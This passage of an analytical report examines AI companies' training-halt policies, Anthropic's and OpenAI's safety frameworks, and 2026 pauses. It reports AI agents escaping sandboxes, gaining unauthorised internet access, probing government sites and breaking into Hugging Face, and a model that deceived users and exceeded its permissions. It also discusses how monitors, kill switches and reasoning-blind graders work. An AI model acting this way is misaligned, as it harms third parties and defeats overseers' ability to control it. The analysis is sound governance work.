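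Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, gives another reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could force Anthropic into very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious problem for any halt rule if the company that would have to halt also judges the tests. As the biology cases showed, those judgements now depend heavily on expert opinion, which leaves a lot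 of room for wishful thinking. Removing the halt reduces that incentive, but so would having somebody else judge the tests.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

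This leaves out the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a competitor is close behind and careless. It also leaves out cases where the evidence about competitors is unclear, and companies don't usually publish the state of their unreleased models. Under Anthropic's earlier rule, uncertainty about its own models was a reason to act, but now a lack of evidence about competitors means it has no duty to delay.

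The research threshold is hard to pin down as well. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the cause. Doubling here means achieving two years' progress in one. Suppose that a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute by 9, and at double speed the year's multiple would be

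$$9^2 = 81$$

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a comparable test, but it requires progress to run at five times its 2024 speed for several months. A model also reaches this level if it can act as a research scientist of superhuman ability.

Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed on grounds of speed if AI greatly accelerates research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic's reason is that the existing trend in progress might then continue. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which matters because both promises to delay depend on it.

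Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It tracks its progress in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, ahead of a January 2027 target. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them.

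In November 2026 Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. This promise applies whatever the model's test results. Outsiders could check a fixed period more easily than a judgement about risk, at least if they had access to the company's records. But two weeks is short, and Anthropic can use the model for such research afterwards even if it has found no new safeguard.

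The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with OpenAI's 2025 framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that affects training | Automated AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards | Critical in any of the three areas: halt development. High: tighter security during development |
| Threshold that affects only release or use | Help with known or novel chemical and biological weapons: filters, access limits and security, with no promise to halt | High in biology or cyber: safeguards against misuse before release |
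| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee oversees the decisions |
| Are outsiders told? | Yes, through public Risk Reports with some redactions. For an internal model with significantly greater risks in automated research or misalignment, an analysis within 30 days | Yes, for major deployments, with some redactions. No clear promise for a model that stays unreleased |
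| Exceptions | The delay ends if Anthropic loses its lead. No duty to delay if a close competitor is careless | May lower safeguards if a rival has confirmed weaker ones, on three conditions |

OpenAI and Anthropic promise only limited outside review. OpenAI promises independent testing of some models "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a model.

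### Why the promises are hard to write

Some of the vagueness comes from the subject itself. Painter says that many of the companies METR helps with a policy ask whether a test measures added danger or only shows that a model can explain what a web search would find. A threshold therefore needs a baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High level in biology, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons. With a fixed baseline, a company can't argue that its model adds nothing because a rival released a similar one last month. The company considers rivals only when it decides how strong its safeguards must be or whether to delay.

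Companies also ask Painter whether they have the resources for the security. A start-up with fewer than 30 employees can reach the frontier of AI research, but it might have to move all of them from research to security to protect its weights properly. For an AI that can automate research, the policies may call for protection against theft by governments, and experts disagree about whether a company can achieve that. A company that promises to halt until it has such protection could therefore have to halt indefinitely.

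Painter also expected the tests to become a problem. Most early policies relied on showing that a model was unable to do something dangerous. METR spent months building AI research tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and models at the time already did about as well as people do in the first two hours. Most of Anthropic's tests for automated research have since become too easy for its models. Once a developer can no longer point to tasks its model fails, it has to argue that its monitoring and safeguards work, and a precise threshold for that is much harder to write in advance. Anthropic gives this as a reason for replacing lists of required safeguards with a general requirement for strong arguments.

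METR's original proposal also allowed a developer to continue if it believed that other companies' models already posed an intolerable risk and that stopping would make matters worse. The developer would then have to warn the authorities, argue for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was already present. Painter thought in 2025 that companies needed to spell out these duties.

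Anthropic has since done some of this. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its Risk Report must cover the comparison and what the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement but not a call for regulation.

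### Does a promise bind if its author can rewrite it?

Critics of voluntary policies say a company will keep a promise to halt only until keeping it becomes expensive, and will then rewrite it. Their best example is Anthropic's 2026 revision of its policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepts that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says Anthropic was responsible for this.

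A commenter on the same post objects that Anthropic could have said from the start that the promise depended on other companies. The objection seems right, because the sentence stating the commitment in the 2025 version includes no such condition, and a promise that holds only if competitors join in is much less useful to anyone relying on it.

Smaller changes also fit the critics' account, though Anthropic gave a reason for each. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy allowed six months, because the company had found that the shorter interval led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it released its first model under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic dropped that standard's requirement to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that attackers were more likely to get around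 the filters than to steal the weights. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was changing its own obligations around the time they became inconvenient, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

The argument about careless rivals gives a reason why an unconditional promise may be unwise, but it does not answer the critics' point that the promises do not bind. The strength of that reason depends on the developer's lead and the length of the halt. A developer that leads by four months and stops for six weeks still has a lead of about two and a half months if its rivals keep to their pace. If it is level with them, or must wait for a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, it may fall behind for good. In the earlier break-even example, a halt that averted 2% of the harm instead of 20% was worthwhile only if the danger was ten times as likely. Competition can raise the required probability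 that much and still leave some halts worthwhile.

The argument also assumes that a careful company does more good at the front than slightly behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to spread good practice by example, as when job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular policy. Mowshowitz points out that a company can also do this from second place, and that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing itself. The case for staying in front is stronger for research that needs the most capable models. Neither side has good evidence about how much influence a company would lose by falling a few months behind.

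The policies have some force. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew it needed them, and OpenAI applied its strictest rating to its flagship model. Anthropic must also share its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, let staff report violations anonymously and commission a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures. These measures make it harder to break a promise quietly, but they do little to prevent the company from revising it openly. Anthropic's board can approve a new version after consulting the trust, and the company may publish it on the day it takes effect. A notice period of several months, or a rule that no revision applies to a model already in training, would make it harder to drop a promise just when it starts to matter.

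California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but developers still write those frameworks and have a reason to promise less. Anthropic covers its legal duties in documents separate from its voluntary policy. OpenAI published a legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

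Both companies now say they want common rules. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind less careful ones.

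## What does halting training involve, and what allows it to restart?

A developer that halts training must stop the run, protect the weights, and identify which of its other work depends on the same model. It then looks for the cause of the test result and decides how to proceed, including whether training may resume. How quickly it must stop depends on the stage of training. A few extra hours of pretraining do little harm because the model is only learning to predict data, but during reinforcement learning the model may be running code and using tools, so it can cause damage while staff discuss the result.

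### Stopping the run

To stop a run, engineers shut down its processes and keep the last checkpoint, but this can go wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring caught a model getting around its internet restrictions during training. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

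In November OpenAI introduced a central stop switch called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets its own ID. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. The job stops getting output within 35 seconds of a stop order. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets output.

This design does not rely on the job's own code to carry out the stop order. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, and in September staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results or false-alarm figures for Control Room.

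### Securing the model and stopping related work

Investigators need the last checkpoint to study the capability and earlier ones to see when it appeared, so a developer has good reason to keep them despite the risk of theft. The developer can reduce that risk by moving them to more isolated machines and giving fewer people access.

The developer also has to decide whether its staff may keep using the model. A halt achieves less if researchers use the halted model to write code for its successor. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company restored limited access after it turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

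Other runs may also have to stop if they start from the same base model, use the same training tasks or run on the same insecure machines. A model can also affect others if developers use it to write their training data or grade their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site, says OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model so that they can undo the effects.

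After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then examined the jobs one by one. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure machines. A broad pause based on what jobs can do also stops harmless work, but it catches dangerous jobs that nobody had connected with the problem.

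### Why the capability remains

Stopping a training run leaves the weights as they were, and people may later get more capability from them by finding better prompts, connecting the model to new tools or letting it work for longer. AISI's cyber results for Mythos Preview, for instance, were still improving when the attempts reached their token limit. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) warns that later improvements and new uses can create risks that tests before release did not find.

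Small improvements matter most in long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model completes each with probability $s$, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is $s^{32}$. With $s = 0.95$ it is 19%. A tool that raises $s$ to 0.98 raises the overall chance to

$$0.98^{32} \approx 52\%$$

without any change to the weights. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so the figures only illustrate how sensitive long tasks are to reliability.

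Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually takes far less computing power than the original training, so a rule that stops only very large runs would not cover it. A developer that keeps a halted model in use should keep testing it with current tools and methods, since an old result may understate what the model can now do.

### Finding the cause and choosing a way forward

The developer can first test a series of checkpoints for the capability. A sudden rise after one stage of training suggests that the data or tasks in that stage caused it, while a steady rise suggests that the capability grew out of general skill. Researchers can then check a suspected cause with an ablation experiment, in which they repeat part of the training without it, often on a smaller model.

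Sometimes a dangerous capability has no separate cause that a developer can remove. A model that is very good at finding software faults can help people repair or exploit them, and the developer may not be able to take away its ability to exploit faults without damaging its ability to repair them.

| Way forward | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The capability appeared late, after a stage the developer can identify | It may come back if later training is too similar |
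| Retrain on different data | Particular data taught the capability | Slow and expensive, and the model may learn the same thing from other data |
| Run at smaller scale | The cause is unclear and the developer needs evidence | A capability may appear only at full size |
| Add safeguards and continue | The capability comes with skills the developer wants | Filters don't help if someone steals the weights |
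| Delete the model | The developer can't secure it | Destroys evidence, and anyone with the same methods can train it again |

A developer can combine these. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour. When it confirmed that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber, OpenAI chose to strengthen the safeguards and release the model. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its permissions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a report that the company wants to go back to the same base model and put it through new reinforcement learning. That makes sense if the faults came from training after the base model, but it would do little about a dangerous capability already in the base model.

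Adding safeguards is usually the fastest option, so developers may choose it even if it doesn't solve the problem. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that developers should deal with problems early, for instance by choosing training data more carefully. They point out that safety training at the end may make unsafe behaviour rarer without removing it. However, retraining from the start could take months, and better data may not remove a capability that comes from general skill. Changing the data looks more promising for dangerous knowledge with few other uses than for software skills.

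### What should have to be true before training resumes

If the test result was a false alarm, the developer can restart by showing that the model lacks the capability. If the capability is real and the developer keeps it, more capability tests won't help, so the restart condition has to concern the safeguards. For example, it could require that outside attackers fail to get past the filters or that checkpoints fail to escape their test environment.

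Under OpenAI's monitoring rules, a stop may need little evidence. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Nobody could assemble good evidence in 30 minutes that a frontier run is safe, so stopping on little evidence only makes sense if the developer requires more evidence before it restarts.

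Part of the difference follows from probability alone. Take the earlier example of a developer that starts out 5% confident that its model is dangerous, and whose test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result lowers the probability of danger to 2.3%, just under the break-even figure of 2.5% for a halt that averts 2% of the harm. If the test flags the model, however, the probability rises to

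$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = 24\%$$

Three clean repeats would bring it down only to 2.7%. The developer needs a fourth to get below 2.5%, even though the level of risk it accepts has not changed. This calculation assumes the repeats are independent, which is unlikely when the same test is run on the same model. The developer would usually learn more from a different test, preferably run by different people.

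There are also reasons to set a lower limit on acceptable risk for restarting training than for halting it. If the two limits are the same, small variations in test scores can halt and restart a run repeatedly. The developer may also have changed the model specifically to pass the test it failed, which makes a pass less informative. And halting again cannot undo some harms, such as theft of the weights.

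But if the restart condition is very demanding, managers may expect a halt to last indefinitely. They will then be reluctant to start one and may look for reasons to dismiss the alarm. GovAI identified a similar incentive in Anthropic's old policy. A developer can reduce this reluctance by stating in advance which tests and safeguards would end the halt, and by restarting in stages, beginning with a small run.

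According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a broader condition, under which developers would agree on limits that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that the conditions for passing the first limit focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

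Perplexity is a continuous measure, so it could give earlier warning than a test that models suddenly begin to pass. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at dangerous tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect such gains.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a condition for restarting its riskiest kind of training, frontier reinforcement learning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though the company calls that standard "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

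*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make in a safety case: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system could cause one but would behave well, or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. An evaluation that finds a dangerous capability weakens the first argument and often defeats it, so the developer has to rely on the others.

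OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on controls and good behaviour. The table draws on The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and on Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article published on a Chinese financial news site.

| Part | What the developer has to show or do |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | AI agents and people have checked the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating. Graders penalise attempts to exploit a task. The developer tracks whether the model recognises tests, and sets levels at which this blocks further progress |
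| Containment | Several layers of isolation hold against attacks by checkpoints of frontier models. The developer stores records of the agents' actions so that nobody can alter them |
| Monitoring | A live system catches known kinds of misbehaviour at a high rate. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically |
| Review | A colleague writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team replies. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run |
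| If the case fails | A plan is ready to pause all related runs when a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument |
| Investigation | Researchers look for the root cause of a serious incident. The developer informs affected outsiders as soon as possible and later publishes its findings |

The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a grader penalised a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Monitors that read the reasoning would then miss the cheating.

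By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and linked those cases to Control Room. This gives the requirement some force inside the company and makes the quality of the review important. The three people who can veto a run all work for OpenAI. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies would see the safety cases and that auditors would get enough access to check them, but neither is listed as having a veto. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He thinks the guidelines are a large improvement but would not be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

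Safety cases also fit training less easily than they fit a finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment in a given context, but during training the system keeps changing. A case written for one checkpoint may not hold for another a few days later, so the developer has to either predict how far the model could improve before the next review or update the case often.

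The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. They deal mostly with what a model might do on its own during training, so a model could satisfy all of them and still give a user effective advice on building a weapon. A developer that halts training over this kind of misuse risk needs further conditions for restarting, including security for the model's weights and safeguards for eventual users.

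### What a halt costs

For a rough figure, suppose a halt idles 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, for 14 days. At an assumed price of \$2.50 per accelerator-hour, the cost is

$$100{,}000 \times 24 \times 14 \times \$2.50 = \$84 \text{ million}$$

or \$6 million a day. A company that owns its chips doesn't pay this as rent, so for such a company the figure is an estimate of the value of the computing it gives up.

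The estimate is too high if the chips do other work in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that when OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% within a week, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2%. If Astra-class models had been using half of the total, the other models took up about 29% of the freed capacity. If they had been using a quarter, the figure was about 87%.

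The estimate is too low in other ways. It leaves out the engineering work needed to restart, the extra computing for monitoring and any training the developer has to repeat. Going back three weeks to an earlier checkpoint would cost another \$126 million at the same computing price. The estimate also omits revenue lost by delaying the product and the advantage rivals gain. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure.

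A halt may also delay systems that defend against other AI. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki, who considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but adds that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument is weaker for a short halt, and weaker still if the developer can defend with its existing models while it fixes the new one.

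### Does a halt lead to a larger jump later?

A common objection to halts is that they only postpone progress and then release it all at once. People often call the accumulated potential a "compute overhang". The argument depends on several premises, each more convincing for a long halt than for a short one.

The argument's first premise is that companies keep installing chips and researchers keep finding more efficient training methods during the halt. This is plausible, but unused computing time can't be saved for later, so only the added chips and better methods carry over. A long halt might also slow both kinds of progress, because investors might pay for fewer chips and researchers need computing power to test new methods.

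The argument then assumes that developers will use the whole increase as soon as the halt ends. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that effective compute grows ninefold a year and the halt does not slow it. After $t$ years, the available increase is $9^t$:

| Length of halt | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3 times |
| 1 year | 9 times |

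An increase of 9% is small compared with the fourfold increase that METR uses as a trigger for new tests. At this rate, a halt would have to last about seven and a half months to reach that trigger. A developer can also limit the step through its restart conditions, for instance by testing the model after each doubling. Competition makes such a limit harder to keep, because a rival may take a larger step.

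The last premise, that a large jump is more dangerous than the same progress in small steps, is the most convincing part of the argument. With intermediate models, developers can find faults while the stakes are lower and everyone else has time to adapt, but a halt removes some of that experience.

But the halt does not make models more capable on a given date than they would otherwise have been. If a model that would have arrived in June arrives in December, developers have six more months to prepare for it. Whether that outweighs the lost experience depends on how they use the time. They can secure the weights or repair a faulty test environment without a new model, but they may be unable to study a new kind of deception until they have a model that shows it.

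When a single developer halts, its competitors still build the intermediate models, and the developer usually falls behind. The overhang argument is therefore a poor reason to reject a halt of a few weeks at one company. It is a serious objection to a year-long, industry-wide halt that stops only the large runs, lets the supply of chips grow and then ends all at once.

### When the model is already in use

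A developer may discover a dangerous capability only after releasing a model, and halting further training does not affect the copies already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a response process that starts with preparation, moves through monitoring and analysis to carrying out the correction, and ends with recovery and follow-up.

The corrections listed in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* range from limits on particular users, frequency of use, features and permitted uses to shutdown as a last resort. If a model is good at breaking into networks, for example, the developer might first stop it from running code for unverified customers. The developer could take the model offline if people were already using it for attacks, or if nobody could tell who was doing so. The developer needs good logs to make this choice, and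 should set the thresholds beforehand.

Shutting down a popular model may disrupt the work of thousands of customers, so companies have a reason to delay. O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the disincentives. A fallback model would make the decision to shut down easier, as would contracts that warn customers of a possible interruption. Ee and colleagues recommend that developers share their response plans with the relevant US agencies, and note that regular rehearsals can improve readiness for a real incident.

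These corrections work because the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once it has published the weights, it can take down its download page and ask hosting companies to remove their copies, but it can't stop people who already have the weights from using them or make them switch to a safer version. The remaining options are to warn potential victims and strengthen outside defences, for example by repairing the software flaws the model can exploit. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence of safety before it publishes weights than before it offers access it can withdraw, particularly since later tools may make the same weights more dangerous.

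## What happened when developers stopped or delayed training in 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for weeks at a time, and OpenAI and Meta held back models for safety reasons. Only one of these cases, the halt to some work on OpenAI's Astra, clearly followed a dangerous-capability finding. Several others followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and in some cases accessed computer systems without permission. Anthropic says its latest delay did not follow an incident.

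| Case | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Restart condition | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Agents' unauthorised behaviour | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems, wider monitoring | Two outside researchers reviewed the monitoring, but not the restart |
| OpenAI, Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra work that fell short of stricter security rules | Varied by job | Each job meets the new rules | None reported for the restarts |
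| OpenAI, largest planned run | Both of the above | A large reinforcement-learning run for a future version of Astra | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | None reported |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Reinforcement learning on frontier models, and their internal use | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | None reported for the restart |
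| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer | Models' unauthorised actions in cyber tests | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Unclear for the training itself | None reported |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on security and alignment | None reported for the delay |
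| Meta, Muse | Safety and security concerns | A launch | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Astra's cyber rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyber capability. It had come to that view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. A model can reach this level by exploiting unknown flaws in many systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

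OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, but let work that already met them continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily" told the administration it planned to delay the release.

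Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model until then, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found more flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

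In a post on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. The evidence of skill is strong, but the rating still involved some judgement, because the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and the expert assessments that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. In the same post, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release.

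The biology ratings of 2025 showed that companies would add safeguards without proof of a dangerous capability. In the Astra case, OpenAI went further and stopped some of its work because it couldn't rule the capability out. But it didn't stop everything, and it had a good idea of which controls it needed. A company might be less willing to stop all its work and wait for a safeguard that nobody has invented.

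There is also reason to doubt that the Astra case applies to biology. OpenAI considered that severe cyber harm could come from a malicious user or from the model itself taking unauthorised actions. The second can happen during training, because the model is already running code on the company's machines. A model that knows how to make a pathogen poses much less danger of this kind during training, because somebody has to do the laboratory work. A developer could therefore accept the reasoning behind the Astra pause and still keep training after a worrying biology result, as long as it secured the weights and held back the release.

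### OpenAI's pauses after unauthorised behaviour

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this pause on 18 August without giving the dates. The Associated Press places it in July and Fortune in August. In August OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the preliminary evidence about Astra, while in its September post it linked the two-week pause to the incident. The capability finding and the agents' behaviour therefore can't be fully separated as causes.

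OpenAI says it "did not halt all research" during the pause, because some jobs resumed under stricter controls. Other work stopped for longer than two weeks. On 18 August, many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Before restarting that run, it wanted better evidence that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked. It has not published a test score or error rate that would have been sufficient evidence of either. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

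About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident "proved insufficient". OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

There are two accounts of why OpenAI paused training. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI later said the trigger was the September model's internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that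 it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September, five days before the disclosure. The dates fit OpenAI's account better, though the company may have widened the pause during those five days.

This second pause was broader than the first because it covered internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. To test its safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

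This restart condition is more concrete than August's because it involved an attempt to defeat the safeguards. But the word "trivially" means that harder ways around them could remain, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. Training had already been running for three weeks, so outsiders could not examine the case for resuming beforehand.

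### Anthropic's summer pause

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents it reported in late July. According to Fortune (2026), one of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test by AISI. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a narrower pause, limited to its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It had also halted outside cyber evaluations.

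Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that researchers who normally work on pretraining helped with safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. This is a useful way to organise a halt, because managers who want their staff back have a reason to finish the repairs. But the criteria applied to the teams' return, so we can't tell from them what Anthropic required of a model before resuming its training.

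Testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards when the incidents happened, so the models differed from the versions released to customers. The incidents are therefore better evidence about the risks of testing than about the released products. A developer can't avoid testing if it wants to know what its models can do.

### Releases that OpenAI and Meta held back

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved poorly in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Good behaviour in one version evidently does not guarantee good behaviour in the next, so a developer would have to repeat its propensity tests for each version, as it does its capability tests.

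Holding back a model's release protects customers, and other people the model might affect while acting for them, but the company can keep training, developing and using the model unless it restricts that separately. The same applies to Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg said had delayed launching a model in its Muse family because of safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He seems to have meant that companies can already hold back particular models when they find a problem.

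### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In an explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security for the weights and better alignment than it could offer at that time. He denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

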